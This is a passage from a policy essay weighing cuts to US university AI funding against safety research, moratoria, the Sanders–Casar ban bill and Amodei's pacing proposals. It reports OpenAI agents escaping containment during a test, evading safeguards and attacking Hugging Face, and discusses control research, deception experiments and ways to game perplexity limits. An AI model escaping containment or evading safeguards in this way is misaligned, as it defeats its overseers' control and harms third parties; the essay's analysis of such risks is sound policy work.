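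It is less clear whether AI research lost money. The NSF planned in its 2026 budget request to spend slightly more on AI than in 2024, with less in the computing directorate and more in biology and the geosciences. But by the National Science and Technology Council's broader count, the request would have cut the NSF's AI spending from $825 million to $517 million.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in a single year, according to Stanford HAI. The cuts may have contributed, but so may stricter immigration policies, and the number had been falling since 2017.

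Frontier AI has continued to improve quickly during the cuts. This shows that companies can make rapid progress for a year or two while universities lose money, but not that they could do so indefinitely. Most doctoral students who lost funding in 2025 would not have graduated yet, and companies can still use everything that universities published before then. Courts also restored some of the grants, and rapid growth in corporate spending could have hidden a small slowdown. If Hinton is right that the damage from lost basic research takes about twenty years to appear, the full effect of these cuts will not be clear until the 2040s.

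The White House is trying to speed up AI while changing how it funds universities. In his July 2026 report, Kratsios called for research money to favour individual scientists over "legacy institutions" and for agencies to support new kinds of research organisations outside universities. The $200 billion in his report is the government's entire annual research portfolio, though TechRadar and Bunch described it as the amount being shifted away from universities. The Congressional Research Service put the total at $192 billion for 2025, and universities receive about a third of it.

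Agencies had 90 days to plan how to carry out the report and must follow the accompanying guidance in their 2028 budget proposals, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science* (2026). Any effect on frontier AI is therefore still to come.

The plan centres on the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade with AI. Agencies committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Not all of this is new money for research, because the commitments include datasets, facilities and future funding opportunities as well as awards (UIDP, *3-Minute Read*, 2026). The guidance for 2028 describes Genesis as a way to use AI throughout science, "rather than crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already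 abundant".

The administration's 2027 budget request would cut non-defence research by 10% while providing $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Congress may not agree. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, want a modest increase for the NSF, and that the funding deadline is 11 December.

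Suresh Garimella, president of the University of Arizona, chairs a committee that advises the Department of Energy on Genesis. In the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), he recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped containment during a routine security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose services much of the AI industry uses. He wants Congress to spend at least $3 billion a year on Genesis from 2028, and universities like his would receive some of the money. He argues that the answer is to build AI responsibly, with security designed in from the start.

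Someone who fears a loss of control has more reason to worry about Genesis than about a typical university grant, because Genesis would combine companies' frontier models, government supercomputers and automated laboratories. A halt limited to universities would let the government's own laboratories continue that work.

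## What a halt would cost, and selective funding instead

Halting university grants would slow safety research along with capabilities research, and it could raise the risk of extinction if it slowed safety research more. Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away and researchers also need ten years to learn how to control them. A halt that slowed companies by 5% would delay the systems by about six months. If it also slowed safety research by 10%, the control methods would be about 13 months late and would arrive seven months after the systems. If it slowed safety research by only 3%, the methods would be ready two or three months before the systems.

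### How much safety research universities do

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 383 from five leading companies. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities. Citations don't show who had an idea first, and companies often refine concepts that academics established.

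Most university research on AI is not about safety. Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 12% of the same six universities' output on generative AI and 16% of the companies', after dividing the credit for shared papers. A halt would therefore stop much more non-safety research than safety research, though some of the non-safety research only applies AI to a particular problem and would not help anyone build a more powerful model.

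Safety research has also spread well beyond the organisations that specialise in it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or specialist funder, counting the big AI companies. Many of the other 804 presumably came from ordinary university departments, whose researchers may have no specialist funder to turn to if they lose a grant.

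### Who pays for safety research

Private donors give far more money to work devoted to AI safety than the American government does. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million from private funders in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, though some of the money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total.

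*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million from Canada. But it counts only grants it could itemise. Its NSF figure is just $20 million, and its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

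That $20 million was for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of it. The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards and has since archived the call for proposals. Ending programmes like this would take little money from safety research. Ending ordinary computer science grants would take more, because professors also do safety work with the students and computers those grants pay for.

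Donors could probably afford to replace the funding that safety research would lose in a halt. Universities receive around $700 million a year of the NSF's AI money. If 12% of that supports safety research, in line with the share of papers, replacing it would cost about $84 million, less than 5% of what private funders expect to give in 2026. This weakens the claim that a halt would cripple safety research, but it assumes that donors would find the right researchers and keep paying them. In 2022 the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a fund that had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in about half a year, and some recipients had to give money back.

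### Testing, advice and training

Companies have a stake in how tests of their own products turn out, so governments need testers who don't work for those companies. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a way to generate strings of seemingly meaningless text that made chatbots answer requests their developers had trained them to refuse. They developed the method on freely available models and found that it also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems.

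A halt to university AI research would not end independent testing. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report, is a nonprofit, and the British and American governments have their own testing institutes. The loss would be greater in subjects that companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues found 53 papers on misinformation from universities and 8 from companies, and only academics were still paying attention to bias. Professors already work with poor data, because outside researchers can seldom see companies' records of how people use their systems.

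Universities also have ethics boards that review experiments on people. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that companies and nonprofits generally lack such boards, which makes risky studies harder to run there. One such study might test whether a chatbot can talk people into dangerous beliefs. Some of the experts also doubted the rigour and neutrality of companies' research.

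Governments rely on academics for advice as well as tests. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes the evidence on AI's risks for governments. Its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a halt drove more professors into companies, officials would have fewer experts to consult outside the firms they might regulate. Professors who stayed could still give advice without a grant, but over time fewer would have recent experience in AI research.

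Grants also pay for doctoral students, some of whom go on to do safety research. Privately funded programmes train people too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led more of the conference papers than any other organisation it tracked. But MATS led only 48 of more than 2,300 papers, so it could hardly replace the universities.

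### The case against public money for safety research

Some people who fear extinction think safety research can bring it closer. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues developed the method in 2017 to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice throughout the industry.

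Defenders of such research reply that companies would soon have found the method anyway, and that safety researchers are too few to account for much of AI's progress. But if the first reply is right, defenders can also claim less credit for the method's safety benefits, since companies would soon have had those too.

Critics add that some safety problems may have to be solved in sequence. If a theory takes 25 years to develop because each step depends on the one before, hiring more researchers will not speed it up. A project that solves an easy safety problem but makes powerful AI arrive a year sooner could then do more harm than good.

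*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how closely measures of safety track general ability. It scored several dozen language models on capabilities by combining their results in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. It then calculated how well the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety test, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. Two common tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62% with the capabilities score. Different tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the alignment tests were largely measuring ability.

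This shows that a laboratory can improve its safety scores by building a more powerful model, and that a funder who rewards those scores may pay for capabilities research without meaning to. It does not prove that safety research made the models more capable, because larger models may do better on both kinds of test.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* makes a different argument, that cautious companies may put themselves at a disadvantage by acting on safety findings while reckless ones ignore the findings and pull ahead. That is plausible for findings that would lead a company to delay a release or turn down a contract. It doesn't fit reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies of every kind adopted because it made their products better.

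Oliver Habryka, who launched a platform for private safety grants in July 2026, has argued against government funding of safety research. In an online discussion of the NSF's plans to fund such research, he called the agency's involvement "likely net-negative for the world". He thought the field already had plenty of money and more would make little difference. He wrote that everyone he had spoken to who took government grants seemed to regret it, because the grants distorted their research. He believed funders like the NSF had derailed other fields, including nanotechnology.

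Habryka also worried that if prestigious institutions study how superintelligence might end the world, governments may conclude that it is powerful enough to be worth racing for. He thought it plausible that publishing *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger, had been bad for the world. He called his comment a very rough outline and said he was still confused about this last point.

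Growth in private giving has strengthened Habryka's point about money, but his evidence on distortion is a set of private conversations that nobody else can check. Other people concerned about safety wanted the NSF involved, and *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* presents the programme as the result of a year of negotiation. Habryka's argument also leaves open what should happen to the NSF's other AI grants. If he is right, a halt would do less damage than its opponents fear, because the safety research it ended would have been less valuable than they assume.

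### The cost to medicine and other sciences

A halt that covered every use of AI would heavily affect medicine, because the National Institutes of Health accounts for 30% of federal AI research money, or about $1.3 billion a year. The NSF also funds research institutes that apply AI to drug discovery and to new materials for energy, giving each about $4 million a year (Griffin, 2026, *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*).

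Companies would continue some of this work, especially where they could sell the result, but they publish much less than universities on how AI performs in hospitals. Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers on medical settings and 9 from companies.

These losses could easily exceed the $33 billion used earlier to illustrate the cost of a ten-year halt. At $13.7 million per life, a one-year delay to one treatment that would save 1,000 people a year costs $13.7 billion, over 40% of that. A government could avoid nearly all of these losses by halting only research on general-purpose models, but then it would have to separate dangerous research from the rest.

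### Reserving a third of the money for safety

A government could change what its grants pay for instead of stopping them. In October 2023, more than 20 academics, including Bengio and Hinton, asked companies and other funders of AI to spend at least a third of their budgets on safety and ethics. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for as much as half, or one dollar on safety for every dollar on capabilities, according to Hemmadi's (2023) *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

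Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto repeated the demand in May 2024, when 25 scientists published their recommendations in *Science*, and explicitly included public funders. The University of Oxford reported that Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, another of the 25, said "we need more research on AI, not less". He wanted more public money for trustworthy AI and continued academic research on less capable open-source systems.

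A government could meet the demand without reducing capabilities research. If safety now receives 8% of the $4.2 billion in American federal AI research money, close to its share of recent conference papers, the government could raise safety's share to a third by moving about $1.1 billion from other AI research, which would cut funding for that research by more than a quarter. Or it could add $1.6 billion for safety without cutting anything else. Someone who thinks public grants are speeding up dangerous AI would want the first option, but both meet the demand as written.

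The research agencies would have to decide which projects count as AI safety research, and specialists do not agree on a definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found no widely accepted standard and wrote its own, as it explains in *How we define AI safety*. Using that definition, the observatory estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 2% of AI research is on safety. Other estimates are several times higher.

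| Source | Research counted | Period | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English or with English abstracts | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| University of Oxford | AI publications | 2024 estimate | 1–3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at two leading conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six universities | 2020–2025 | 12% |
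| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies | 2020–2025 | 16% |

Part of the difference is real growth, but much of it comes from what each count includes. Strauss and colleagues included bias and reliability, while fairness and truthfulness were separate categories in the conference count. An agency could therefore get much closer to a third by relabelling grants it already makes. Applicants would help, since a professor working on more accurate language models can truthfully say that accurate models are safer.

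NSF officials tried to prevent this by writing in their call for safety proposals that safety "requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Ren and colleagues suggest a stricter check, in which anyone who proposes a safety test reports how closely its results track general ability. An agency could then refuse to count a project as safety research if its only measure of success was a test that closely tracked general ability. This would catch some relabelled capabilities research. It would not help with projects to understand a model's inner workings, which may have no such test, and a low correlation does not show that a project is useful. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of general ability, so an agency often could not apply the check before awarding a grant.

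Reserving a third of public money would also not slow companies down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research can succeed only if someone can slow or stop AI development. Researchers learn by studying existing systems, so if companies replace those systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study each one. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if nobody can halt a system that fails them.

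### Reviewing projects before funding them

An agency could also assess each project's dangers before funding it, as American agencies have done for some experiments on dangerous pathogens. The nearest proposal for AI is milder. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious people misuse AI, but by the time a paper appears, the agency has already paid for the work.

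Agencies could adapt the idea to grants by asking applicants which AI abilities their project might improve and how much computing power it would use. Agency staff would clear most proposals and send the worrying ones to a panel of outside experts. This initial screening would be essential because the NSF alone receives about 50,000 applications a year. The panel could recommend refusing a project, limiting the size of its models or keeping some results private.

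The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a private funder that mostly supports work on AI risk, began something similar in 2026. Manifund reports that the fund asked nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants with disputed benefits and harms. The organisations could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but they could not decide which grants were funded. The fund's organisers had wrongly said the panel could veto grants, and later acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from their own evaluators. If a funder devoted to reducing AI risk has this much difficulty with 35 grants, a public agency would have much more with thousands.

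Reviewers would probably judge projects best when their use is obvious. A panel could have foreseen that FlashAttention would make large models cheaper to train, since that was its purpose. But a panel would have had little reason to stop the Montreal researchers who developed attention to translate long sentences. If the danger comes from unexpected discoveries, a review will miss many of them, because neither the applicant nor the panel knows what the project will find.

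Reviewers would also need to decide whose misuse to worry about. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that methods for controlling what a model says can be used for censorship as well as safety, but it rejects a halt to alignment research because badly aligned systems could do more harm as they become more autonomous. There is good reason to appoint reviewers from outside government, since a panel of officials might be slow to object to a method that would help their own government control what people read.

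### Public programmes for research on AI risk

A third approach is to create programmes specifically for research on the danger. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed a bill to do this, which his office describes in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. It would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. Sherman's office consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

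Sherman argues that companies have no interest in paying for such work, so the government must. His statement that "virtually no research is being done" on the problem is too strong, although some of the most relevant research areas are small. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 2,328 safety papers, of which 34 were about scheming and deception and nine were about methods for controlling systems that might be working against their users. Those figures leave out reports and workshop papers, where much of this research appears.

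Sherman speaks of spending "a few million" dollars, which would add little to what private donors already give. Authorising the grants would not provide the money, which Congress would have to approve separately. In June 2026 he drafted an even weaker measure, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), which provided no funding and asked Congress only to declare that the government should work with frontier AI companies on this research.

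Under the bill, NIST officials would presumably have to decide which projects fit its list of dangers. Self-replication is fairly easy to test for, because researchers can see whether a system can copy itself to another computer. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and the argument from power-seeking does not depend on a system being self-aware. The tests could also be misused, since a company could train a system to pass a self-replication test as easily as it could use the test to detect the ability.

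A bill that Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August 2026 would avoid much of this difficulty. It would direct NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and would let federal evaluators request more information from companies, MeriTalk reported. Officials would watch for the runaway improvement that many signatories fear, without having to choose which university projects are safe.

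The government has already started a larger programme for universities, AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF run with NIST's center. It will fund research on interpretability, control and making systems resist attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that the problems it covers offer no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them, and promises university teams access to frontier models and computing power. The first projects can cost up to $1.5 million each and last a year, and the budget can include students' stipends, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. In August 2026, the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

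A governing council chooses the projects from a list of problems that officials drew up after a workshop with eight frontier AI companies. The list is meant to serve national security, and several of its problems, such as how to contain an AI agent that nobody can trust, would matter to anyone worried about losing control of AI. But the organisers also want the research to speed up AI. NSF's *AI Forge* says that such work can accelerate the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies, and Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said the programme "will propel advancements in AI capabilities". Teams are expected to release their results under open licences, so any company could use them. A council with these aims has little reason to reject a safety project for also making AI more powerful.

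## Moratoria on frontier AI development as the alternative

Most people who want to stop dangerous AI work would limit large training runs rather than research grants. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal settings. Officials can count the chips and measure their electricity use, but they can only guess what a theorem or doctoral thesis will lead to. A limit on training runs would also apply to companies, which train nearly all the leading models.

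Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In practice, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so a run of 10^25 operations would take about a month on 10,000 chips, or about eight years at a university laboratory with 100 chips.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government tracking who could train a frontier model would therefore have few places to watch.

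*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an American bill that would ban the construction of new AI data centres instead of restricting training runs. It quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 and 2025 statements in support, but neither statement asks for a stop to construction. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already have.

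### Four proposals

In March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the first of two essays on slowing AI down without stopping it.

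| Proposal | Scope | Trigger | Enforcement | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Large training runs worldwide | A ceiling on computing power that falls over time | Chip tracking and, if necessary, military force | No set end |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | 10^24 operations, or research leading towards superintelligence | Chip tracking and inspections | Development can continue safely |
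| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and, temporarily, advanced AI in the United States | Superhuman ability, or 10^25 operations | A new federal department and criminal penalties | Repeal for the ban; new rules for the pause |
| Amodei | Frontier companies | A model more capable than earlier ones | Outside evaluators inside companies, then legislation | A waiting period, or better safeguards |

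Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, so he called for an indefinite moratorium, in effect a ban, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The only exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology, and he would have dropped even that if it complicated matters. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

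Few governments would accept a nuclear risk to stop a danger they consider speculative. The draft treaty relies on inspection instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members register any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor smaller ones, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would have to consider stopping projects like Tri Dao's work on FlashAttention, which made large models cheaper to train. The treaty would restrict some university research more severely than a funding halt, because researchers could not use private money to continue it.

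### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban AI systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' first definition, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that match human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so.

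The definition does not specify whether a system has to beat an average person or the best experts. If beating an average person is enough, some current models might qualify. AI may soon meet even the higher standard. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, wrote that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

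The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which its summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by filling the posts and issuing weak rules, because the bill doesn't require evidence that AI has become safe.

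The prohibition covers any "person or entity", so it would bind universities and professors regardless of who funds their work. It would affect very few of them, because hardly any university could train a model with 10^25 operations. Safety researchers might be among the exceptions, because academics often train a company's released model a little further to see how its behaviour changes. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. If further training of such a model counts as work on an advanced system, a doctoral student using only a handful of chips could violate the prohibition.

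Another part of the bill might apply to smaller models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The difference matters to universities because researchers train small models to deceive in order to test ways of detecting deception. A ban that applied to models of any size would end those experiments unless Congress made an exception.

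The sponsors point out that companies have already promised to stop in some circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and similar promises by Meta and OpenAI. Casar said that no other industry decides for itself how much risk the public should bear. Under the bill, individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

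*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

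Voters seem more favourable than Congress. On 9 September, two weeks before the bill was introduced, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of over 1,300 likely voters. As Common Dreams paraphrases the question, the firm asked whether they would support a temporary pause on advanced AI development together with a permanent ban on developing "superintelligent programs", and 68% said they would, while 25% said they would oppose it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

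That question combines two measures, so voters couldn't express support for a temporary pause alone. The paraphrase also doesn't mention prison terms or competition with China. Wording made some difference in 2023. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found 51% support and 25% opposition for a pause on some AI research, while YouGov's polls that year, which Rethink Priorities considered less neutrally framed, found 58% to 61% support. The polls suggest that a pause is popular, but they are not evidence that people would still support one after hearing what enforcement involves.

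### Amodei's essays on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejected both a ban and a pause. He wrote that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had changed his mind about speed because AI had advanced much faster since the summer by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

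He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models are far more informative and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

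His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with regulators, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

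In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. Governments could block a dangerous release or training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wants this wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

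Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz.

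### How much time the delays would buy

Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better training methods, so the run that starts in January can produce a better model than the run planned for November would have. He thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

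A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that slows capabilities research, the total effect of Anthropic's measures would be larger than 2 to 3 days.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

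| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waits | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waits | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waits | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day waits | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
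| 60–90-day waits | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waits | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The waits delay progress so little because a company can keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer waits also assume, generously, that the waits begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. All these numbers depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up AI research, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. But even if the true delays were twice as long, 60-day waits would delay progress by about eight months, less than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

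The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI development should stop rather than slow down. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Amodei's new offer amounted to slowing to 85. The comparison is fair if researchers can't learn how to control AI while development continues. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the opposite claim, that they learn this by studying increasingly capable models.

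Other proposals would limit how good a model may become before its developers understand it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

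One advantage of perplexity is that companies already calculate it. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it reflects only the first stage of training, and models learn much of their skill at coding and science in the second. A company could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite and it would appear hopeless at prediction. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of measures.

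### Rivalry with China

The most common objection to any American halt is that China would overtake the United States. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei, who shares part of this concern, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a two-year halt would use up all of it.

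One reply is that the United States can slow China too. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This reply is a good defence of a delay of weeks or months, but a weak defence of a stop lasting years.

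Lifland therefore wants an agreement with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Under his plan, the United States would pause first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would still have lost part of its lead during the talks, so the plan depends on recognising quickly when the talks have failed.

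Sanders compares such an agreement to nuclear arms control, noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles and let each side station inspectors at a factory in the other's country. But both governments already feared nuclear war. A similar treaty on AI would require leaders in Washington and Beijing to fear losing control of superintelligence more than they feared the other side having it.

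The underlying disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would obey whoever built it. If it would, a Chinese one might give the Chinese government enormous power, and stopping alone could be disastrous for the United States. If nobody could control it, as Yudkowsky expects, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one. Neither country would gain by building one first, and each would have good reason to join a moratorium if it believed the other would comply.

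### Secret training runs

A country or company could agree to a moratorium and then continue development in secret. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI everywhere, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

American export controls give some idea of the difficulty. The Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month. Officials who failed to notice the shipments would probably also struggle to find the chips, especially if the owner divided them among several buildings.

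Secret work at the frontier would be much harder. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 chips about four years. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, so a secret project would need far more chips than for the final run alone. It would also need hundreds of skilled people to keep quiet. So even if inspectors miss small violations, they may still have a good chance of discovering an attempt to overtake everyone else.

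Evaluators inside companies could detect violations that satellites and chip records cannot, such as the use of a prohibited model for research. Amodei calls evaluators' access to companies the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development. This access would work best in countries where evaluators can report violations without fear of arrest.

### Catching up after a stop

Progress might jump when a moratorium ends because companies would have new methods and chips they had not been allowed to use. This build-up is called an overhang. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. If a limit covers only large training runs, researchers can keep discovering better algorithms, and a company that breaks the rules or steals those algorithms could advance very quickly.

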